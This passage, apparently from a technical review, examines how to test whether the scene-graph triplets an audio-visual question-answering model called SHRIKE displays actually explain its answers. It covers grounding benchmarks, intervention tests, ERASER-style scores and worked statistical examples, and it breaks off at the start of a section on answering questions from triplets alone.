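Checking a sample by hand would directly test whether the triplets are correct. Experts already inspected and corrected some of SHRIKE's labels, but Qi and colleagues don't report how many they changed. A random sample of 1,000 labels would give a good estimate of overall precision but would contain only about one "hold" triplet. It would be better to sample each relation separately and to check both the decoder's predictions and the labels it learned from.

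### A wrong answer with missing triplets

Qi and colleagues blame one wrong answer on missing loudness comparisons. Its trace contains triplets about position and loudness, but none that compare the other instruments. The researchers attribute this gap to the uneven distribution of loudness labels, which makes quieter or less prominent instruments hard to judge.

The label counts make this plausible. There are about 4,100 labels for each possible "play" or "hold" triplet and 2,800 for each possible position triplet, but only 145 for each possible loudness comparison. The decoder may also have learned to leave comparisons out because the drafting prompt allowed only one per segment.

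A reader would find a missing triplet hard to notice. Suppose a piano, a violin and a flute are playing, the violin is the loudest, and the trace includes (piano, left, scene) and (piano, louder than, flute). Both triplets are true, so precision is 100%, and they make "piano" look like a reasonable answer to a question about the loudest instrument. The trace is missing (violin, louder than, piano), and only recall would detect the omission.

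Finding out whether the missing triplets also caused the wrong answer would require adding the comparison and running the model again.

### Asking a model to cite its evidence

The triplets in a trace can also be true but come from the wrong part of the video. If the question is which instrument comes in first, (person, play, piano) is good evidence when it comes from the opening segment but poor evidence when it comes from 40 seconds later. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao et al., 2026) tests whether omni-modal models can find the moments that support their answers. The models cite time spans instead of triplets, but a similar test could be applied to the segments that a trace's triplets come from.

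EvaOmni has 392 videos, each between 1 and 12 minutes long, and 1,027 multiple-choice questions. Five doctoral students wrote the questions and marked the audio and video segments that support each correct answer. Other annotators then checked each question and its evidence, and about 18% of the original questions failed. Hu and colleagues also had two AI models try to answer the questions without the audio, the video or both, and revised any that the models could still answer reliably.

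A model receives one frame per second and the full audio. It must return an answer, one or more time intervals for the sound and one or more for the picture. Hu and colleagues give it two scores, in which s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- coverage score = (s/2) × (share of marked sound intervals it hits + share of marked picture intervals it hits)
- bottleneck score = s × the smaller of IoU(sound) and IoU(picture)

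Any overlap counts as a hit in the coverage score. For the bottleneck score, IoU is the time covered by both the model's and the annotators' intervals, divided by the total time covered by either.

Suppose the annotators marked the sound from 10 to 16 seconds and from 40 to 44 seconds, and the picture from 12 to 20 seconds. A model answers correctly, citing the sound from 8 to 18 seconds and the picture from 10 to 26 seconds. It hits one of the two sound intervals and the only picture interval, so its coverage score is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. For the sound, the cited and marked intervals share 6 seconds and together cover 14, so the IoU is 6/14 = 0.43. For the picture, the IoU is 8/16 = 0.50. The bottleneck score is the smaller of the two, 0.43.

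If the model had cited a whole minute for both, its coverage score would have been a perfect 1, but its bottleneck score would have fallen to 8/60, or 0.13. SHRIKE's six-second segments would have a similar but smaller problem. If the evidence lasts two seconds, citing the segment that contains it gives an IoU of at most 0.33.

The table shows some of the results, in per cent:

| | Correct answers | Coverage score | Bottleneck score |
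|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini3.7-Flash | 79.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini4-Argon | 61.4 | 43.0 | 19.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 24.8 | 8.3 | 2.8 |

Gemini3.7-Flash did best on all three measures. Wrong answers score zero, so dividing by accuracy gives the average score for correct answers alone, which is about 89% for coverage and 44% for the bottleneck score. The model usually found roughly the right parts of the video but was imprecise about where the evidence started and stopped. The human experts could pause and replay the videos, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the model's.

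Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, at the bottom of the table, generated the final version of SHRIKE's labels. Answering EvaOmni's questions is harder than labelling instruments in six-second segments, and Hu and colleagues screened those questions with a closely related model, which may have lowered Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's scores. Its EvaOmni results are still a reason to check the timing of SHRIKE's labels by hand.

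Models often answer correctly without citing the right evidence. Gemini3.7-Flash's accuracy rose from 73.6% on the middle of EvaOmni's three levels to 79.1% on the hardest, but its bottleneck score fell from 29.2% to 12.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the evidence may be enough to rule out the wrong options.

They also divided the answers by whether the evidence was well placed, meaning an IoU of at least 0.5 for both sound and picture. For Gemini3.7-Flash, 41.8% of answers were correct with well-placed evidence, 38.2% were correct without it, and 5.8% were wrong despite it. The share of correct answers with poorly placed evidence rose from 32.9% at a threshold of 0.3 to 78.2% at 0.7, so these figures don't measure how often the model guessed.

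The marked evidence seems useful. When Hu and colleagues gave MiMo-V2.5 the correct intervals and a description of what happens in them, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.6%. Some of that gain may come from the descriptions, which could make the answer easier to infer without the video.

### Answers that need only text, sound or picture

A question that a model can answer from its wording alone is a poor test of whether the model uses a trace. Qi and colleagues extended SHRIKE to WorldSense, one of the existing benchmarks that Hu and colleagues checked for such questions. They tested two models on each kind of input alone, ran each model twice, and counted a question only if all four runs gave the right answer. On WorldSense, the models met this standard on 14.4% of questions with only the text, 14.2% with only the sound and 15.7% with only the picture.

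These percentages can't be added, because some questions may appear in more than one group. They also include some lucky guesses. If two models each picked one of four options at random and then repeated that guess, both would be right 6.25% of the time. On EvaOmni, after its screening, the figures were 1.8% for text and 1.0% for sound.

One of the music examples in WorldSense asks which instrument is on the right, with guitar, cello, banjo and guzheng (a Chinese zither) as the options. A model could answer from the sound of the guzheng alone, so a trace that included (guzheng, right, scene) would look like a perfect explanation even if the model had not used any information about position.

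SHRIKE correctly answered 31.21% of the WorldSense questions in Qi and colleagues' test, compared with 29.08% for QA-TIGER. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Because SHRIKE's accuracy is so close to guessing, a correct answer accompanied by a relevant triplet is little evidence that SHRIKE used the triplet.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

EvaOmni's scores combine all the evidence for an answer, so they don't show which step of the reasoning went wrong. *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores each object a model mentions, though only for still images. The model writes out its reasoning and marks the exact pixels of each object it refers to. Human annotators marked the relevant objects for the benchmark's 304 questions.

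The first score, *logic quality*, is the share of relevant objects that the model marks. An object counts as marked if the IoU between the model's marking and the annotator's is above a threshold such as 0.5. The second, *visual quality*, is the average IoU of the marked objects. If a question has three relevant objects and a model marks two of them with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.8, its logic quality is 67% and its visual quality is 85%.

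Gemini-2.5 Pro, with a separate program to draw the outlines, had a logic quality of 33.0% and a visual quality of 87.5%. It left out two-thirds of the relevant objects but marked the rest accurately. A smaller model that Yuan and colleagues trained for the task scored 66.3% for logic quality and 87.3% for visual quality. Further training with rewards raised the accuracy of its final answers from 59.5% to 62.1% but improved its account of how it reached them little, since logic quality rose by only 0.7 points and visual quality fell slightly.

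Despite its name, logic quality is a form of recall, and it has the same weakness, since a model that marked every object in the picture could score 100%. Neither score tests whether the model describes the relations between objects correctly. A version for triplets would have to check the relation as well as the two things it connects, because a model could mark a piano and a flute accurately without identifying which is louder.

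### Evidence spread over a long video

Finding all the evidence gets harder as videos get longer. *TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,200 questions about 578 videos that average 35 minutes. For each question, it lists the moments needed to answer it, with an average of 3.68 moments spread over 15.1 minutes.

A SHRIKE-style graph covering 15.1 minutes would have 151 six-second segments and, at SHRIKE's usual rate, about 750 triplets. A reader would have to find the few that matter, and recall over the whole graph would be a poor measure of whether it included them. If a question needs four triplets and a generator finds each one 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would find all four 41% of the time.

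The best model that Feng and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 68.29% of the general questions correctly. It did much better on questions about speech (96.92%) than on those about environmental sounds (63.64%) or counting things in the picture (41.15%). Its accuracy was 18.26 percentage points higher when the first piece of evidence came in the first 20% of the video than when it came after the first 40%. Triplets from late in a long video may therefore need more checking than those from the beginning.

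TraceAV-Bench scores only the answers, so a correct answer gets full credit even if the model missed some of the listed moments. Feng and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, but other shortcuts remain. Ming-Flash-Omni-2.0 answered 49.62% of the questions about background music correctly with only the picture, slightly more than the 46.56% it answered correctly with only the sound. Guessing would have scored 19.27%. The listed moments would be a good basis for a stricter test that also requires models to cite their evidence.

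### Right evidence, different reason

Even perfect scores for truth and timing wouldn't show why a model gave its answer. Hu and colleagues make this point about EvaOmni, saying that matching the right intervals doesn't prove that the model understood or used them.

The test's prompt asks for the answer first and the intervals afterwards, so a model that follows this order could cite the right interval without having used it to choose its answer. For example, it could choose "piano" because of the wording of the question, then search the video for a moment when a piano is playing. The output could look exactly the same if the model had found that moment before choosing.

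SHRIKE produces its triplets before it answers, so it can't generate them afterwards to fit the answer. But even if an annotator confirms that (person, play, piano) is true and comes from the right segment, SHRIKE might still have reached the answer "piano" through the bypass.

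## Testing whether the answer depends on the triplets

When a piano is playing in a video, SHRIKE may display (person, play, piano) and answer "piano" even if its classifier ignores the graph. An *intervention* can show whether the triplet mattered, unlike watching the model run on more videos, because it changes the triplet inside the model and keeps the video the same. If the answer depends on the triplet, the answer should sometimes change too.

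The test has to use the model that produced the trace. Qi and colleagues' comparison with versions trained without a graph doesn't do that.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, found that retraining and editing can give opposite impressions. They studied text models that answer common-sense questions with help from a graph of general knowledge, which has triplets such as (child, at location, classroom). One part of each model encodes the text, another encodes the graph, and the classifier receives both, so the text is a bypass. Raman and colleagues trained the models, froze them, and then altered every triplet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model on two sets of questions:

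| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model trained without a graph | 62.00 | 53.41 |
| Original graph | 68.00 | 57.21 |
| Every relation replaced with an implausible one | 67.60 | 52.22 |
| Output of the graph encoder set to zero | 66.40 | 53.99 |

The edits suggest that the triplets matter more on CommonsenseQA than on OpenBookQA, although the gain over the model without a graph is larger on OpenBookQA (6.00 points against 3.80). Replacing the relations with nonsense removes the whole gain on CommonsenseQA but only 0.40 points on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA model keeps 4.40 points of its gain even when the classifier gets nothing from the graph, so most of that gain probably comes from how training with a graph changed the rest of the model.

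### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual scores for this kind of test come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models that cite passages in support of their answers. Let x be the full input, r the cited part, and m(x)ⱼ the probability that the model gives to j, its original answer. Then:

- comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ
- sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

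Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer drops when the cited part of the input is removed, so a high value means that the part mattered. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only the cited part is kept, so a value near zero means that the part was enough. A good explanation therefore scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives the answer "piano" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 if we remove the two triplets in the model's trace, and to 0.84 if we keep only those two. Comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the triplets, is 0.55, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only them, is 0.06, so the model's answer depends mostly on the triplets in its trace.

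For SHRIKE, the full input to the classifier includes the bypass. With the scores from the earlier invented example, and "piano" and "flute" as the only two possible answers, a softmax gives the following probabilities:

| Input to the classifier | Score for "piano" | Score for "flute" | Probability of "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets and bypass | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.948 |
| Bypass alone | 5.1 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
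| Triplets alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.450 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.948 − 0.957 = −0.009, because the model is slightly more confident without its triplets. Sufficiency is 0.948 − 0.450 = 0.498, which is poor. Measuring sufficiency with the bypass still on would give zero, which would look like a perfect score.

Both scores need a comparison with random removal. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model on a set of factual claims to verify, removing increasing shares of the words with the highest attention weights. The model's confidence fell by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.034 when they removed words at random. When they chose the words with LIME, a method that estimates importance by altering the input many times, it fell by 0.212. The model therefore depended on particular words, but attention weights were hardly better than chance at identifying them.

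Repeated evidence can also hide the answer's dependence on a triplet. If someone plays the piano for the whole minute, SHRIKE's graphs may contain (person, play, piano) ten times, so the test has to delete all ten copies at once. The sound features may also be enough to identify the piano, in which case the answer could change only when both the triplets and the bypass are removed.

### A procedure for SHRIKE

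Qi and colleagues report no test of this kind. One would be fairly cheap to run, because the edits come after the graph decoder and the selection step, and only the last part of the network has to run again. The steps could be:

1. Choose questions that the trained model answers correctly, ideally one per video, since questions about the same video share most of their features.
2. Have people mark which displayed triplets bear on each question, without telling them how the model reacts to edits.
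3. Delete, swap or replace those triplets and record the new answers.
4. Make the same edits to triplets that should not matter.
5. Change features without changing their labels, and labels without changing their features.
6. Change the bypass and leave the triplets alone.

For the question "Is the piano louder than the flute?", the relevant triplet might be (piano, louder than, flute). A researcher could delete it by substituting the feature of an empty slot, swap it by using a feature labelled (flute, louder than, piano) from another video, or replace it with one labelled (violin, louder than, flute). The swap is the most informative edit because it predicts a particular new answer, "no". If the answer changes to "no" far more often after a swap than after a deletion, the model is probably using the direction of the comparison. SHRIKE's vocabulary allows swaps only for loudness, since it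 has no labels such as (piano, play, person).

The main control should be selected triplets that have nothing to do with the question, such as (piano, left, scene) for a question about loudness. Triplets that the selection step dropped are a weaker control. Editing them after the selection can't change the answer, so it checks the researcher's code more than the model. Editing them before the selection is a little more useful, because an edited feature might then score high enough to be selected.

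In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) used a similar control with six language models, giving them 50 triplets as text with each of 125 factual questions. Some of the triplets formed a path from the question to the answer. Canedo scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The score rose by only 0.003 when Canedo replaced triplets outside the path until about half the prompt came from an unrelated question, but it fell from 0.627 to 0.231 when the path was replaced too. The models therefore depended on the path, not just on having 50 triplets in the prompt.

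Replacing a triplet removes a true statement and adds a false one. In Canedo's experiment, the models scored 0.299 with no triplets, because they could answer some questions from memory. Most of the fall to 0.231 therefore came from losing useful facts, and only 0.068 came from adding misleading triplets. Comparing deletions with replacements would separate these effects in SHRIKE.

Editing labels and features separately tests for leakage. SHRIKE's classifier never receives the labels, so editing only the displayed text cannot change the answer. The informative edit keeps the label and changes the feature, for example by replacing a feature labelled (person, play, piano) in one video with a feature from another video that has the same label. A reader would see the same trace, so if the answer changes more often than under the control edits, the classifier is using something that the label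 leaves out.

The bypass edit can give the classifier conflicting information from its two sources. Suppose the piano comes in first in one video and the flute in another. The classifier could receive the triplet features from the piano video with the sound and picture vectors from the flute video. Its answer to "What is the first instrument that comes in?" would show which source had more weight.

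### Reading the results

Suppose a researcher runs these edits on 400 questions that a model originally answered correctly. All the counts here are invented:

| Edit | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Replace selected but irrelevant triplets (control) | 22 |
| Delete relevant triplets | 45 |
| Replace relevant triplets | 82 |
| Replace relevant features, keeping the same labels | 60 |
| Change labels only | 0 |
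| Replace the bypass | 290 |

Replacing relevant triplets changes more answers than the control does, but some difference would arise by chance. *McNemar's test* is suitable because both edits use the same questions. It needs the counts in this form:

| | Control edit changes the answer | Control edit leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant edit changes the answer | 12 | 70 |
| Relevant edit leaves it alone | 10 | 308 |

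The test uses only the 80 questions where exactly one of the two edits changes the answer, leaving out the 12 where both do and the 308 where neither does. If relevant triplets mattered no more than irrelevant ones, the 80 should split roughly evenly. They split 70 to 10, which gives a statistic of (70 − 10)² / (70 + 10) = 45. Values above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so 45 is very strong evidence that the relevant triplets matter more. The effect is (82 − 22)/400, or 15 percentage points.

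The unedited model is the wrong comparison here because the researcher chose only questions that it answered correctly. An edit can therefore turn right answers into wrong ones but never the reverse, so almost any disturbance would look significant.

The other counts make this invented model's trace look much less faithful. Keeping the labels the same still changes 38 more answers than the control, compared with 60 more when the labels change too. Much of the triplets' influence therefore doesn't seem to need a change in anything that a reader can see. The bypass matters far more than either. Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

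| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Relevant edits change many answers, mostly to those that the new triplets support, while same-label and bypass edits change few | The trace is close to a true account of how the model answers |
| Relevant edits change no more answers than the control, while bypass edits change many | The triplets are decoration |
| Same-label edits change about as many answers as edits that alter the label | The answer depends on the features, but not much on what their labels mean |
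| Editing the triplets or the bypass alone changes few answers, but editing both changes many | Either source is usually enough |
| Relevant and control edits both change many answers | The editing itself disrupts the model |

When someone edits a language model's reasoning, the answer may stay the same because the model ignored the edit or because it corrected it. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model is adding 3 apples to 5, and someone changes its working to "5 + 7 = 12". The model may go on to answer 12, ignore the altered line and answer 8, or point out the mistake and answer 8. Only the text it writes after the edit distinguishes the last two cases. SHRIKE writes nothing between its triplets and its answer, but repeating the edit with the bypass switched off would show whether the bypass had kept the answer the same despite the false triplet.

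### The objection that edited inputs are unnatural

Editing the triplets might change a model's answer merely because the edited triplets are unlike anything in its training. For instance, SHRIKE's classifier always gets ten triplet features per segment, so a segment with most of them set to zero would differ from everything it was trained on.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) illustrates the problem in models that classify molecules. When researchers isolated the parts of toxic molecules that supposedly explained the classification, the model's internal vectors for those parts were closer to its vectors for non-toxic molecules. A sufficiency test would give such an explanation a lower score even if the model had based its original answer on that part. Unfamiliar inputs can also make explanations look better than they are. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ways to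 raise an explanation's score on word-removal tests by exploiting how a model behaves on such inputs.

One solution is to remove the evidence from the training data as well and retrain. This makes the edited inputs familiar, but it produces a different model, so the test has the same weakness as SHRIKE's published comparison. Another proposal, also described in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, adds randomly masked copies of the examples during training. A version of SHRIKE trained with random triplets missing would handle deletions better, so the test would be fair to that version. However, that version might depend on its triplets more or less than the published one does.

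*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) recommends replacing features with different values instead of deleting them, which is why the procedure above uses triplet features from real videos. This helps, but the combination of these features can still be unnatural.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that combining parts of two natural internal states can produce an unnatural one. In their proof, a model's natural states are the points on or inside a circle of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at 1.41r from the centre. Combining triplets from a piano recital with sound from a flute recital could likewise put the model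 in an unnatural state.

Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common ways of editing neural networks. They call a shift harmless if the later layers respond as they would have without it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. A pernicious shift can produce the answer the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a training penalty kept the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They present the penalty as a first step toward a solution.

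For SHRIKE, the objection is weaker than for most networks. If its classifier is the single layer that the paper describes, an edit only adds to or subtracts from each answer's score, and there are no later layers where it could activate a hidden pathway. The scores could still change sharply if an edit produced a combination of numbers that never occurs in real features. The control edits help detect this, because if unnatural features alone changed answers, replacing irrelevant triplets would change them too. In the invented results, replacing irrelevant triplets changed the answer in 22 of 400 cases. This comparison is useful only if the control edits are about as unnatural as the others, which a researcher could check by measuring how far each edited set of features is from the nearest natural one.

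### Corrupting the picture or the words

Researchers have already run similar tests on models that reason about still images. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two vision-language models that zoom in on parts of the image as they write out their reasoning. These cropped regions are supposed to be visual evidence for the answer.

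Liu and colleagues corrupted the two kinds of evidence separately. For the text, GPT-4o inserted mistakes with small changes of wording. For the picture, they moved and resized each crop so that it had little overlap with the original. V* Bench asks about small details in high-resolution images, and HR-Bench uses even larger images in a 4K and an 8K version. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

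| Model | Evidence corrupted | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | Crops | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crops | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

All six changes for text are statistically significant by McNemar's test, and none of the changes for crops are. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their visual evidence.

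That conclusion is probably slightly too strong. The text stayed fixed while they corrupted the crops, and it may already have contained what the model had read from the crops. If a model zooms in on a cap and writes that the cap is black, moving the crop afterwards leaves "black" in the text. The experiment shows that the crops add little once the text is there, but the crops may have helped to produce that text. The models also still had the full image and could have relied on it when a crop was bad.

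But the crops often showed the wrong part of the picture to begin with, so a user who took one as the reason for an answer would often have been misled. With GPT-4o as the judge, the crops supported the model's answer in only 50.00% of cases for DeepEyes and 26.23% for Pixel-Reasoner on V* Bench.

The words had a clear but limited effect. On V* Bench's spatial questions, which are the closest to SHRIKE's position triplets, Pixel-Reasoner lost only 2.78 points, too few to rule out chance. The changes in accuracy understate how many answers changed, because wrong answers that become right cancel out right ones that become wrong.

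In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made the opposite edit. They kept the reasoning text, blanked the image, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. On chart questions, the log-probability fell by an average of 0.06 for a small Qwen model and 0.97 for a larger one, so the correct answer was typically about 1.06 and 2.6 times as probable with the image as without it. The reasoning text came from the dataset's annotations and may have contained most of what the small model needed.

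They also found that the smaller models often gave the answer a high probability before writing any reasoning. The equivalent test for SHRIKE would be to switch off the triplets and count how many answers the bypass alone determines.

There is less evidence for questions about sound. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes tests on two models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, that answer questions about recordings. Researchers shortened the models' written reasoning, paraphrased it or inserted errors into it before asking for the final answer. They report that the answers mostly followed the altered reasoning and that paraphrasing hardly affected them. This supports the idea that answers about sound can depend on written reasoning, but the recordings had no video, and the reasoning was free-form text rather than a list of triplets.

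### One false statement

A system that passes triplets to a language model as text will sometimes pass a false one. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested what happens when one false statement enters a model's reasoning while the image that contradicts it is still available.

The researchers used ten open-weight vision-language models and 3,000 items, split equally among photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. Each item has a true statement, such as one giving the color of a bathroom's walls, and a false version that leads to a specific wrong answer. They placed one sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The control was a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully.

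For each model, the main results include only the items that it answered correctly both unaided and after the true statement. An error after the false statement is therefore unlikely to mean that the model couldn't see the detail. *Recovery* means giving the correct answer despite the false statement, and *adoption* means giving the wrong answer that it implies. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Items | Correct after neutral sentence | Recovery | Adoption | Recovery with text evidence |
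|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 86 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 79 |
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 87 |

For the last column, Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with text stating the same fact and counted only items that a model could solve in both forms. On photographs, recovery then rose from 50% to 86%. The models could often reject a false statement, but they did so much less reliably when the contradicting evidence was in a picture.

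Adding one sentence to the reasoning changed nearly half of the answers about photographs to the one that the sentence implied. This is encouraging for faithfulness, because it shows that written statements can cause answers. But it is worrying for correctness, because the models often failed to check those statements against an image that they could interpret correctly. If a triplet determines the answer and nothing checks it, the decoder's mistakes will carry over into the answer.

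Even on photographs where a model by itself gave the right answer a probability above 0.99, it recovered only 47.5% of the time on average. Recovery ranged from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

Moving the same sentence from the reasoning to the user's prompt raised recovery from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. So anyone building a system like SG-VLM, which puts triplets in the prompt, would have to test the model they plan to use.

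Attention was again a poor guide to whether a model would err. When two of the models that Lyu and colleagues examined adopted the false statement, their attention was still 1.5 and 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases in which a model attends to the right region but describes it wrongly.

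The photograph items cover colors, materials, and the state or pose of an object. The experiment doesn't involve sound or directly test relations such as "louder than". SHRIKE's classifier also works with features, not sentences, and produces no written reasoning in which it could check a triplet. The results apply more directly to systems that give triplets to a language model as text, where a wrong relation might be even harder to catch than a wrong color.

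### Training with altered scene graphs

Several groups have tried to train models to use visual evidence more reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, do so with scene graphs of still images. GPT-4o first writes a graph from the image, the question and the correct answer. The model being trained uses the image and graph to write a good line of reasoning. The method then finds the part of the graph that this reasoning mentions and alters it in one of four ways:

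- **swap:** (man, look at, motorcycle) becomes (motorcycle, look at, man)
- **replace:** the paper in the man's hands becomes a window from elsewhere in the scene
- **shorten:** the man disappears from the graph, along with all his relations
- **overthink:** an unnecessary detail joins the graph, such as a building behind the motorcycle

The model writes new reasoning from each altered graph, this time without the image. The last stage uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to give the original reasoning a higher probability than the reasoning from the altered graphs.

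The altered reasoning isn't always wrong. In the motorcycle example, which asks what the man is doing, the "overthink" version still correctly concludes that he is inspecting the motorcycle. The building is really there, too. Training against this example may teach the model to be concise, but doesn't teach it to reject a false triplet.

Adapting the method to SHRIKE raises another problem. Wang and colleagues keep only altered graphs whose overlap with the original is between 0.3 and 0.7, so that they are neither too similar nor too different. Their formula compares attributes and pairs of connected things but leaves out the relation between them. Changing (person, play, flute) to (person, hold, flute) would therefore give an overlap of 1, and the filter would discard the altered graph as a near-duplicate, even though this is one of the most important differences for SHRIKE to learn.

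Wang and colleagues compared the full method with training on the good reasoning alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent on HallusionBench, which tests whether illusions and expectations from language mislead a model, and on GQA, whose questions come from scene graphs:

| Model | HallusionBench: original → good reasoning only → full method | GQA: original → good reasoning only → full method |
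|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.28 → 53.28 → 58.25 | 69.40 → 69.60 → 69.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.65 → 62.10 → 65.35 | 62.40 → 63.00 → 63.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.31 → 60.34 → 62.88 | 71.80 → 71.40 → 71.40 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.58 → 57.84 → 61.72 | 60.20 → 60.40 → 60.80 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 26.81 → 39.35 → 46.89 | 73.00 → 73.00 → 73.40 |

The altered graphs added between 2.5 and 7.5 points on HallusionBench, a useful gain, but at most 0.4 on GQA. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, good examples alone account for 19.00 of the 23.97 points gained on HallusionBench. These benchmarks measure whether the answers are right, so they don't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the trained models are more faithful. Showing this would require altering statements in the models' reasoning and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

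### Rewarding better evidence

Liu and colleagues did run an intervention test on a model after training it. They suspected that existing models ignored their crops because training had rewarded zooming in whether or not the crop was useful. Their method adds a reward for *sufficiency*, which is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. This differs from the ERASER score of the same name because it uses a separate model to answer.

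A model could earn that reward by choosing a crop that covers the entire image. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply it by a *minimality* reward, which is the average amount of image data used across a group of responses divided by the amount used in this one. If the responses use 400 units on average and one uses 200, its minimality reward is 2. Without the minimality reward, the crops sometimes grew to cover the whole image, and training became unstable.

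The crops became much better evidence. On V* Bench, they were sufficient in 75.92% of cases, compared with 40.98% for Pixel-Reasoner, the model the method builds on. The answer's dependence on them increased far less. Corrupting the crops lowered accuracy by 3.66 points on V* Bench, up from 1.64, and by 0.63 and 1.66 points on the two versions of HR-Bench. Only the V* Bench result is statistically significant. The drop in accuracy from corrupting the text grew much more, from 8.20 to 17.80 points on V* Bench.

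The same could happen with triplets. Rewarding SHRIKE for triplets that let someone else answer the question would probably make its traces more informative, but the classifier could keep using the bypass.

### Teaching models to recover

Lyu and colleagues tried to make models check what they had written. Doubling the attention to the image changed recovery by only a few points. They also added a sentence to the models' reasoning, proposing to check the image. This raised recovery on photographs for all ten models, by 2.0 to 15.1 points, but lowered recovery on charts by 14.5 points for Qwen3.6-35B. It also made that model doubt true statements, which reduced its accuracy after them from 100% to 79.6%.

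Fine-tuning on examples of recovery worked much better. The examples start with a false statement, check it against the image and go on to the right answer. For a fair comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained other copies of the models on the same items with true statements. The table shows recovery on new items, in per cent:

| Model and kind of false statement | Original | Trained on true statements | Trained on recovery |
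|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, plain statement | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image, ..." | 43.8 | 63.9 | 87.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, plain statement | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image, ..." | 54.8 | 57.2 | 82.8 |

The training examples included only plain statements, so the models had learned something more general than rejecting one phrasing. They also stayed more than 93% accurate after true statements. Lyu and colleagues tested new items from the same three domains, each with one inserted sentence, so it is less clear how well the training would work on a long list of triplets with several errors.

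Better recovery can make a displayed trace less faithful. Before any of this training, more than half of the recoveries in a sample of traces were silent, meaning the model reached the right answer without mentioning the false statement. If a model did this with a list of triplets, a user would see (person, play, flute) beside the correct answer "piano" and could not tell that the model had ignored the triplet. A model that finds a false triplet should correct it in the trace and answer from the corrected version. Repeating the edit on the corrected triplet would test whether the answer depends on it.

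## Testing what a reader can learn from the triplets alone

Editing triplets inside a model requires access to its internals. A simpler test gives the triplets, but not the video, to a separate reader, either a person or a language model. The reader then tries to answer the question or to predict the original model's answer.

Only the second task, predicting SHRIKE's answer, tests what the triplets reveal about the model. Suppose a trace shows a piano playing in the first segment and a flute joining it in the second. A reader asked which instrument comes in first will say "piano", which shows that the triplets contain the answer. But if SHRIKE answered "flute", a reader trying to predict its answer would be wrong, because the trace misled them about how SHRIKE behaves. Both tasks have the same solution when the model is right, so only questions it gets wrong can distinguish the tasks.

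*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor is a person or a language model. Simulatability is weaker evidence than an intervention because triplets can help a reader predict an answer even when the triplets didn't cause it.

### Answering the question from triplets

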